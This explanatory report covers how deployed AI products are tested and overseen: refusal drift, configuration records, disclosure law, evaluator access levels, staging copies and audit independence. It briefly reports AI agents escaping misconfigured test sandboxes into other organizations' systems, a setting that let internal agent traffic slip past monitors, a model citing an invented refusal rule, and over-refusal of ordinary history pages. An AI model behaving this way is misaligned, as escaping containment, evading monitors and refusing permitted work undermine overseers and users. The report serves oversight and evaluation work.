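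To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues ran several pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker," an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in earlier rounds. A real change is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain because there are only single runs from before the increase. The researchers also can't tell which layer changed. They note that Texas was debating a bill on abortion pills at the time, but they have no evidence that this caused the change.

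Asking a model for its reasons isn't a reliable way to learn how a product is configured. In an experiment described in *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, requests to the same model name produced different behavior on two serving routes. About one refusal in ten on one route cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged system prompt, while no refusals on the other route did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer may have added it, and the caller can't tell which.

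A developer or operator with access to both versions can measure the change directly. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language model products safely, sorts each result into an outcome such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorizing an action. If g(x) is the outcome for request x, the drift between version t and the next is

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

In practice, D is the share of test requests whose outcome changed. Suppose both versions refuse 100 of 1,000 requests, but the new one answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The refusal rate stays at 10 percent, but D is 0.06. Testers then read those 60 requests to see whether the changes are improvements. Comparing two runs of the same version shows how much of D is due to chance. D misses changes that don't affect the outcome category, such as when both versions answer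 a request but the new one gives a wrong dose instead of the correct one.

Testing more before an update can't fully replace retesting afterward. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper, uses a proof and experiments to argue that tests of a model's visible answers can't guarantee it will stay aligned after an update. Operators therefore need to know when an update has happened.

### What to record with each result

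A test suite needs a configuration record for every result. Much of it can stay private.

| Field | What to record | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fixed identifier, host, precision and reasoning setting | The weights |
| System prompt | A hash of the full text and a summary of its main rules | The exact wording |
| Tools and permissions | What each tool can read or change, and which actions need approval | Internal names, addresses and passwords |
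| Memory state | Off, empty, ordinary or containing errors, and how testers created it | Real customers' records |
| Filters | Each filter's owner, version and whether it was on | Thresholds and lists of blocked phrases |
| Routing rules | Possible substitute models, what triggers a switch and which model wrote each answer | Prices and traffic volumes |
| Region | Cloud region and type of account | The data center's address |
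| Date | Start and end of the runs | Nothing |

A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter changes it. The pharmacy can publish the hash of its prompt without publishing the prompt, and anyone who later sees the full text can check that it matches. If the prompt is short enough to guess, the pharmacy should add a long random string before calculating the hash and keep the string private. It should also hash the template separately from details that change with each conversation, such as the customer's name, because otherwise every conversation will seem to have a new prompt.

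The record needs a summary of the prompt's rules as well as a hash of the prompt. A hash only shows whether two prompts are identical, so a bank can't use it to decide whether a pharmacy's test results are relevant to its own chatbot. A result is nearly useless if the report omits whether the filters were on, which version was used, or when the test ran.

The record also depends on honest reporting. Abraham and Bucknall note that the model name in an API response is only what the provider reports. The host Replicate goes further by giving every deployment a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available, so an evaluator can request the same one later. The pharmacy would still have to record its own prompt, tools and memory.

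### What developers disclose and what the law requires

Published system prompts describe only one layer of the product. They may also be incomplete, as Grok's published prompt was in July 2025 if xAI's account is right.

System cards cover some of a developer's own products, such as claude.ai with its prompt, but not the thousands that operators build. Even a careful card can combine results from different versions of a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version. But some of its results for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so they don't describe any one product.

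In the US, guidance on recording tests is voluntary. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released draft practices for automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents them as guidance for developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes practices for documenting test settings, tracking results and sharing evaluation details. If an evaluator chooses to test only the bare model, these practices improve the record of that test but do not cover the product.

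The International Network's guidance builds on this draft. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the prompts, the settings and whether safeguards were on, which is much of the record described above. But it mainly covers tests of ability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and tests of what a model tends to do, and refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents.

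A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, covers only public documentation of models. In it, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) define a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes filters that check its output. They explain that methods for documenting whole systems are less mature, and that NIST found no principled way to include some surrounding parts and leave out others.

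The laws go further because they are binding, but they too concentrate on the model.

| Law or code | Relevant duties | Does it reach the product? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models must give companies building on them documentation of the model's abilities, limits and technical requirements | Only the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it keep model documentation up to date; for models posing systemic risk, they also send the EU's AI Office a safety report that includes the system prompt | Mostly the model, with part of the developer's own configuration |
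| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Only the model, except when an incident happens in a product |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Only the model, with the same exception |

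The EU AI Act requires developers to give information about their models to the companies that build on them, which would help the pharmacy understand the model it is buying. This duty doesn't require the pharmacy to tell the developer what it has built. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, do cover the finished product, but an ordinary support chatbot would usually fall outside them.

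The Code comes closest to requiring tests that resemble real use. According to the International Network, it requires model evaluations to show external validity, meaning that the results hold outside the test conditions. A developer could meet this requirement by testing a few realistic set-ups and still have no results for the pharmacy's set-up.

Most of these rules also depend on deciding when a model has changed enough to trigger them. Abraham and Bucknall point out that EU rules use terms such as "substantial" change without clearly defining when a provider must disclose or retest. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training. A new system prompt needs no training, so it could change a product greatly without coming near that threshold.

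Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead. A large change in dangerous abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in behavior would require updated documentation. A change to any surrounding part, such as a prompt, filter or routing rule, would go into a disclosure log within a fixed time. The third trigger would have covered Grok's update, but it would also require an entry for every corrected typo. Abraham and Bucknall don't specify how large a change must be to meet the other two. They also warn that a provider could learn to keep its scores steady on the standard tests while the product's behavior changed elsewhere.

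### Reasons for secrecy

Developers' most serious reason for withholding details is the risk of misuse. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that publishing safety instructions could help attackers write jailbreaks that target those instructions. The argument is strong for filters, because someone who knows the threshold and the blocked phrases can adjust a request until it passes. Even announcing a new filter version could prompt attackers to try again.

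The argument is weaker for system prompts, since some already circulate online and Anthropic publishes the one for claude.ai. An attacker can learn almost nothing useful from a prompt's hash.

Trade secrets are a second reason for secrecy. An operator may have spent months on its prompt, and routing rules can reveal how a company controls its costs. The operator can protect its prompt by publishing only a hash and a summary. The case for hiding routing rules is weaker, since customers have a fair interest in knowing when a cheaper model may answer them. Together AI's practice suggests that companies can disclose at least some of this information and stay in business.

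Customer confidentiality is the best reason for withholding memory. The pharmacy shouldn't publish its customers' prescriptions, and its contracts or privacy law may prevent it from sharing them even with the developer. Testers can avoid most of this problem by inventing a customer history and publishing it with the result. But a failure that depends on one customer's real history may not appear with an invented one. If it doesn't, somebody has to examine the real records under suitable protection.

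Neumann and Singh suggest selective disclosure, in which the amount of detail depends on who receives it. SB 53 already contains a version of this. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as secrecy and security allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. The pharmacy could do the same with its configuration record by publishing the hash and the summary and reserving the full prompt for an evaluator who needs to explain a failure.

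## Giving outside evaluators access to products as deployed

An outside evaluator who receives the pharmacy's full prompt still needs a working copy of the assistant to run it in. Deployment-realistic access means evaluators can test a product with the same layers its users encounter and learn what those layers are. Few evaluators get this access. Developers usually let them call only the model over an API, sometimes with its safeguards removed, without the rest of the product.

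### What evaluators get now

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared whether and how eight developers let outsiders test a recent flagship model. Relying partly on the companies' own survey answers, it found outside testing at five of the eight.

| Company and model | Longest access before release | Least restricted version offered | Does the company store the test data? | Can evaluators publish? |
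|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About a week | Pre-release snapshot over the API | No | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 2 to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not if evaluators ask and it is feasible | Freely for tests of the released model, otherwise with approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 to 5 weeks | Filters off | No | Company staff wrote the reports |
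| xAI, Grok 4 | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | No | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | No | Freely after release |

The figure for Anthropic comes from the survey of access practices in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The Institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

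Giving evaluators long access doesn't guarantee a useful public result. xAI allowed the most time but didn't name its evaluators. More importantly for product testing, none of the five entries describes a company giving evaluators a chat app or coding agent with its layers labeled. OpenAI came closest by offering an API with its normal filters on, as well as versions without them.

Outside evaluators' access changed only partly in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of them were still testing model checkpoints through an API in September. The outside attacks on Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 described earlier concentrated on one layer, the safeguards against hacking.

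The main new development is the embedded assessment, in which evaluators get roughly the access an employee has to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI after agents in a test there had broken into the company Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more embedded assessments.

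Both visits examined internal use of AI rather than customers' products, but METR's results show what outsiders can miss without this access. Changing one setting caused Anthropic's software to mislabel traffic from internal agents, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR judged that this fault would have been very hard to find for someone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer product could have a similar fault, such as an account setting that makes messages skip a filter.

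### Why an API or a user account is not enough

An API leaves out the product's own instructions, tools and memory. Outsiders who tried to recreate ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with circulated prompts and API settings did not reproduce the products' behavior. An ordinary user account includes all the product's layers but hides them, so an evaluator who sees a refusal usually can't tell what caused it.

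Charnock and colleagues note in their January survey that the public product's safeguards can mask the model's abilities, and that its message limits may leave testers with too few results to be statistically meaningful. If an account can send 800 messages a day, 3,000 single-message tests would take about four days, but 3,000 conversations of 20 turns would take 75 days. Testers also can't use the public product until it is released, when a warning comes too late to change the launch.

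Evaluators could open more accounts and run them with a script, but the company may treat this as abuse. Its terms may forbid automated use or attempts to get around filters, so a researcher who does either without permission risks losing the account or facing a legal claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends safe harbors, which are legal protections for good-faith safety research. The protection would apply only to researchers who follow established good practice, and it would have to ensure that someone is still liable for any harm.

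A developer can also put a safe harbor in its contract with an evaluator. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) suggests also requiring the evaluator to tell the developer about any dangerous ability within a set number of hours. But a contract protects only evaluators the developer has chosen to work with. For similar protection, the university groups that compared chat products with APIs would need a public promise from the company or a change in the law.

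### Proposed levels of access

The UK AI Security Institute made an early request, before February 2025, for developers to let it turn safeguards on and off. It also asked for the model they planned to release, a helpful-only version, and a way to fine-tune the model. It wanted regular technical discussions with the developers' staff and a guarantee that they would not log the institute's tests.

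The January 2026 taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues divides access into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the deployed configuration | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, raw reasoning, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | System prompt, permissions, tools and scaffolds | At least 20 business days |
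| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over randomness, probabilities of each output token, filters' responses | Non-public settings for tools, data access and applications | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | The model's internal activations, training with the evaluator's own objective, full access to filters | How the scaffold builds prompts and manages its loop, and how the product filters outside documents | More than 20 business days |

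The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate." It names three standards that a developer's methods can meet, and Charnock and colleagues match their levels to these standards, with AL1 as "best practice," AL2 as "the state of the art" and AL3 as "more innovative" methods. This is their reading of the Code, which they say is open to interpretation, and they relied on what companies had made public. For example, they found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, but xAI's survey answer of over five weeks implies more than 25 business days.

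These levels suit tests of dangerous abilities, where evaluators want the deepest possible access to the model. Someone testing the pharmacy's assistant has little use for the model's activations but needs to know exactly how the tools and scaffold work. None of the three levels lists stored memory or fallback routing. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, so a product evaluator could ask for AL1 access to the model and AL3 information about the configuration, and add stored memory and fallback routing to the request.

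Brundage and colleagues instead propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers, based on how confident an outsider can be in the result. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What auditors can do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Test several versions over an API and switch filters on and off | Differences between the company's documents and its practice |
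| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Remove every safeguard, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems in systems they didn't sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Examine any system or decision, with automatic monitoring for changes | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Inspect deployed configurations, use tamper-evident logs and make unannounced visits | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

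They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. As of January 2026, they did not think the top two levels were feasible yet.

For products, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, where auditors stop taking the developer's word that the system they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues also warn about "portfolio blindness," in which auditors examine a company's best-behaved product and miss a riskier one. But their proposal covers only companies that develop frontier models, so it leaves out businesses like the pharmacy that build on someone else's model. They note that an audit of such a business would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

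### A staging copy with switches

A workable arrangement for products can borrow from all of these proposals. Its main component would be a staging copy, a second running version of the product with the same software, prompt, filters and routing, but with invented data behind its tools. Each surface needs its own copy. Evaluators would also get switches to turn individual layers on or off, the configuration record, prepared accounts, logs, and notice of changes.

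The staging copy must match the live product, and Brundage and colleagues describe testing a staging configuration without checking this as a basic error. Evaluators can start by comparing the hashes and version numbers in the two configuration records. They can then send the same 500 ordinary requests to the copy and to the live product, using accounts the company can't identify as theirs. If the copy and the product give different outcomes for 40 requests, while two runs on the live product differ for only 15, something in the copy is probably different, because chance would rarely produce so large a gap. A close match on ordinary requests is weaker evidence that the copy and the product handle attacks alike, because attacks may reach parts of a filter that ordinary messages never do.

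#### Using the switches

Suppose the pharmacy's staging copy has five switches, one each for the system prompt, the tools, memory, the developer's filters and the pharmacy's own filter. Turning off one layer at a time takes six configurations, including the one with everything on. This can mislead evaluators when two layers do the same job. If the developer's filters and the pharmacy's filter would both block a request, it stays blocked when either layer is turned off alone, so each looks useless.

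Evaluators can solve this by adding five configurations, each with a different single layer on, and a sixth with every layer off, which is the bare model. If the bare model answers the request and each filter blocks it on its own, both filters work and each backs up the other. At 1,000 chat runs per configuration and 6.4 cents a run, the 12 configurations cost about $770. Testing all 32 combinations would cost about $2,000 and would also show effects that depend on particular groups of layers.

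The pharmacy can build four of these switches itself, but only the developer can provide the one for the developer's filters. OpenAI and Anthropic have done something similar for the British and US government institutes, giving them several versions of their filters along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues' January survey. Developers could give ordinary operators a simpler version, a switch that turns the filters on or off, without revealing how the filters work.

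#### Accounts, logs and changes

The prepared accounts would cover the memory states and account types in the test plan, such as an adult account with a month of invented prescriptions in memory and a new under-18 account. Evaluators need to be able to reset each account between runs and send more messages than a customer could.

Logs should show the full text that reached the model, each tool call, the name of the model that answered, and any filter that acted. But evaluators don't want the developer to keep their test questions, and under the EU Code, developers are not supposed to store or analyze outside evaluators' tests without permission. Some safeguards, however, work by storing traffic and looking for patterns across conversations, so a test account that stores nothing may have them switched off. Its results would then describe a less protected product. One solution is to run most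 tests without storage and use normal storage for a separate set that the evaluators are willing to reveal.

Evaluators also need to know when the product changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit result come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as a model version and safety configuration, and that the result expire or go under review when one of them changes. If the cloud host tightened its filter on high doses, the pharmacy's evaluators would get a notice, mark their results on dosage questions as out of date, and rerun those tests.

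In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues argue that a remote copy of a developer's internal systems can easily become outdated because the company keeps changing its models, tools and permissions. They consider this a reason to have evaluators work on site. The problem is smaller for customer products, because a company could automatically rebuild the staging copy from the same files each time it releases an update. On-site visits make more sense for checking that the copy matches the deployed product than for running thousands of chat tests.

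### Keeping the test itself safe

Turning off safeguards is dangerous when a model has working tools. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that AI systems can cause harm during evaluation, including to organizations unconnected to the model. The break-in at Hugging Face is one example. Anthropic later disclosed three cases in which models in hacking tests reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and got into other organizations' systems.

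Lu proposes moving the controls during a test so that evaluators can observe unsafe behavior without letting it do damage. In the pharmacy's copy, the email tool would accept messages but not deliver them. The block on internet access would sit outside the product, where neither the evaluators' switches nor the model's commands could disable it. Evaluators would check this block before turning off any other controls.

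### Leaks and customers' data

Developers' main objection is that giving access could lead to leaks. Hurel and colleagues studied this risk for RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, with support from Google. They used three workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate how much each kind of access increases each of several security risks. The ratings are expert judgments, which the researchers call indicative, and some of the threats remain hypothetical.

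Their results are fairly favorable to product testing. The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk, because an attacker could remove its safety training or plant a hidden instruction, but product evaluators don't need that ability. Access to configuration, including system prompts, gets no high risk ratings, though it gets medium ones for helping people bypass safeguards and for accidental exposure.

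Access to tools and scaffolds gets one high risk rating, because an attacker could leave a back door in a connected tool and keep using it after the test ended. Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords that expire automatically, hardware security keys, only the permissions the task requires, and a checklist for closing accounts. They consider these controls necessary even for evaluators who can only ask questions, because stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse.

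A staging copy also keeps the model's weights on the company's servers, which avoids one of the worst kinds of leak. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Charnock and colleagues' embedded-assessment paper says that evaluators who work in the company's offices don't need login details that travel over the internet, although they may overhear or see things unrelated to their work. The paper suggests separate rooms, company-owned laptops and a waiting period before evaluators can take a job with a competitor.

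Evaluators could examine failures that depend on a real customer's history in a controlled room or system where the company screens anything they take out. Researchers already work with health records this way. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, may eventually let evaluators test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing their tests to the company. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, but as of January 2026 it had done so only on small systems that no customers were using.

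### Cost and independence

The 21-row array of chat tests costs about $1,300 in model fees, while an AAL-1 engagement, the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, would cost at least $300,000. Much of the difference would pay for specialists, interviews and setting up access, and few university groups could afford such an audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a company employee who coordinates each assessment. Developers could also let several evaluators share one staging copy, which would spread the cost of building it.

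Operators have a similar problem. The pharmacy probably can't pay $300,000 for an audit of its assistant, or build a good sandbox alone. A developer could offer a ready-made staging environment with its API, and the pharmacy would add its own prompt, tools and invented records. Evaluators would then have to learn one environment instead of thousands, though they would still have to check what each operator added.

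Companies can also tune a product to pass a test they have seen. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests, and evaluators who choose their own methods and measures. Evaluators can check for tuning by writing new, similar test items and comparing the failure rates. If a product fails 1 percent of 1,000 old items and 5 percent of 1,000 new ones of equal difficulty, the company has probably trained or adjusted it on the old set. Repeating the comparison on the live product guards against the company making only the staging copy safer.

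Better access can make evaluators less independent. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) observes that the most informative data often belong to the company running the system, so the evaluator with the best evidence may also have the most to lose from a bad result. An outside firm that depends on a developer for access and income has some of the same conflict of interest, because it could lose its next contract if it writes a harsh report. Paying the firm the same whatever it finds doesn't fully solve this, and Brundage and colleagues call for research on ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit.

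Charnock and colleagues' September paper recommends that evaluators keep editorial control of their published reports. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unflattering findings, and the report would state whether the missing details affect its conclusions. These terms would give evaluators more control than most of those in the Future of Life Institute's record, where companies could often review or redact results before publication.

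### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests of frontier models. Developers who sign its Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer can skip this if it has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one, or can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. Developers should give the evaluators adequate access, time and computing resources, and information that includes the system prompt. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most tests.

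In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The chapter, in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), states that it is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems, the term EU law uses for finished products. It still has some bearing on products, because evaluations must match the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Charnock and colleagues' January paper notes that evaluators must also assess how well safeguards hold up under attack.

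Even in high-risk uses, where the AI Act covers finished products, Hurel and colleagues note that the company providing the system can sometimes carry out the required assessment itself, without an outside evaluator.

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. California and New York do not require them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The yearly audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Auditors must have technical expertise in AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days.

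Two law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the developer's obligations under the act and its internal controls for meeting them. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the statute, limits it to the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. On either reading, the auditor checks whether the developer follows the rules and doesn't necessarily test any products.

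The law's definition of catastrophic risk narrows this further. The bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly defines it as a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A wrong dose from the pharmacy's assistant would fall far short of that, so an auditor could find the developer compliant without examining the assistant.
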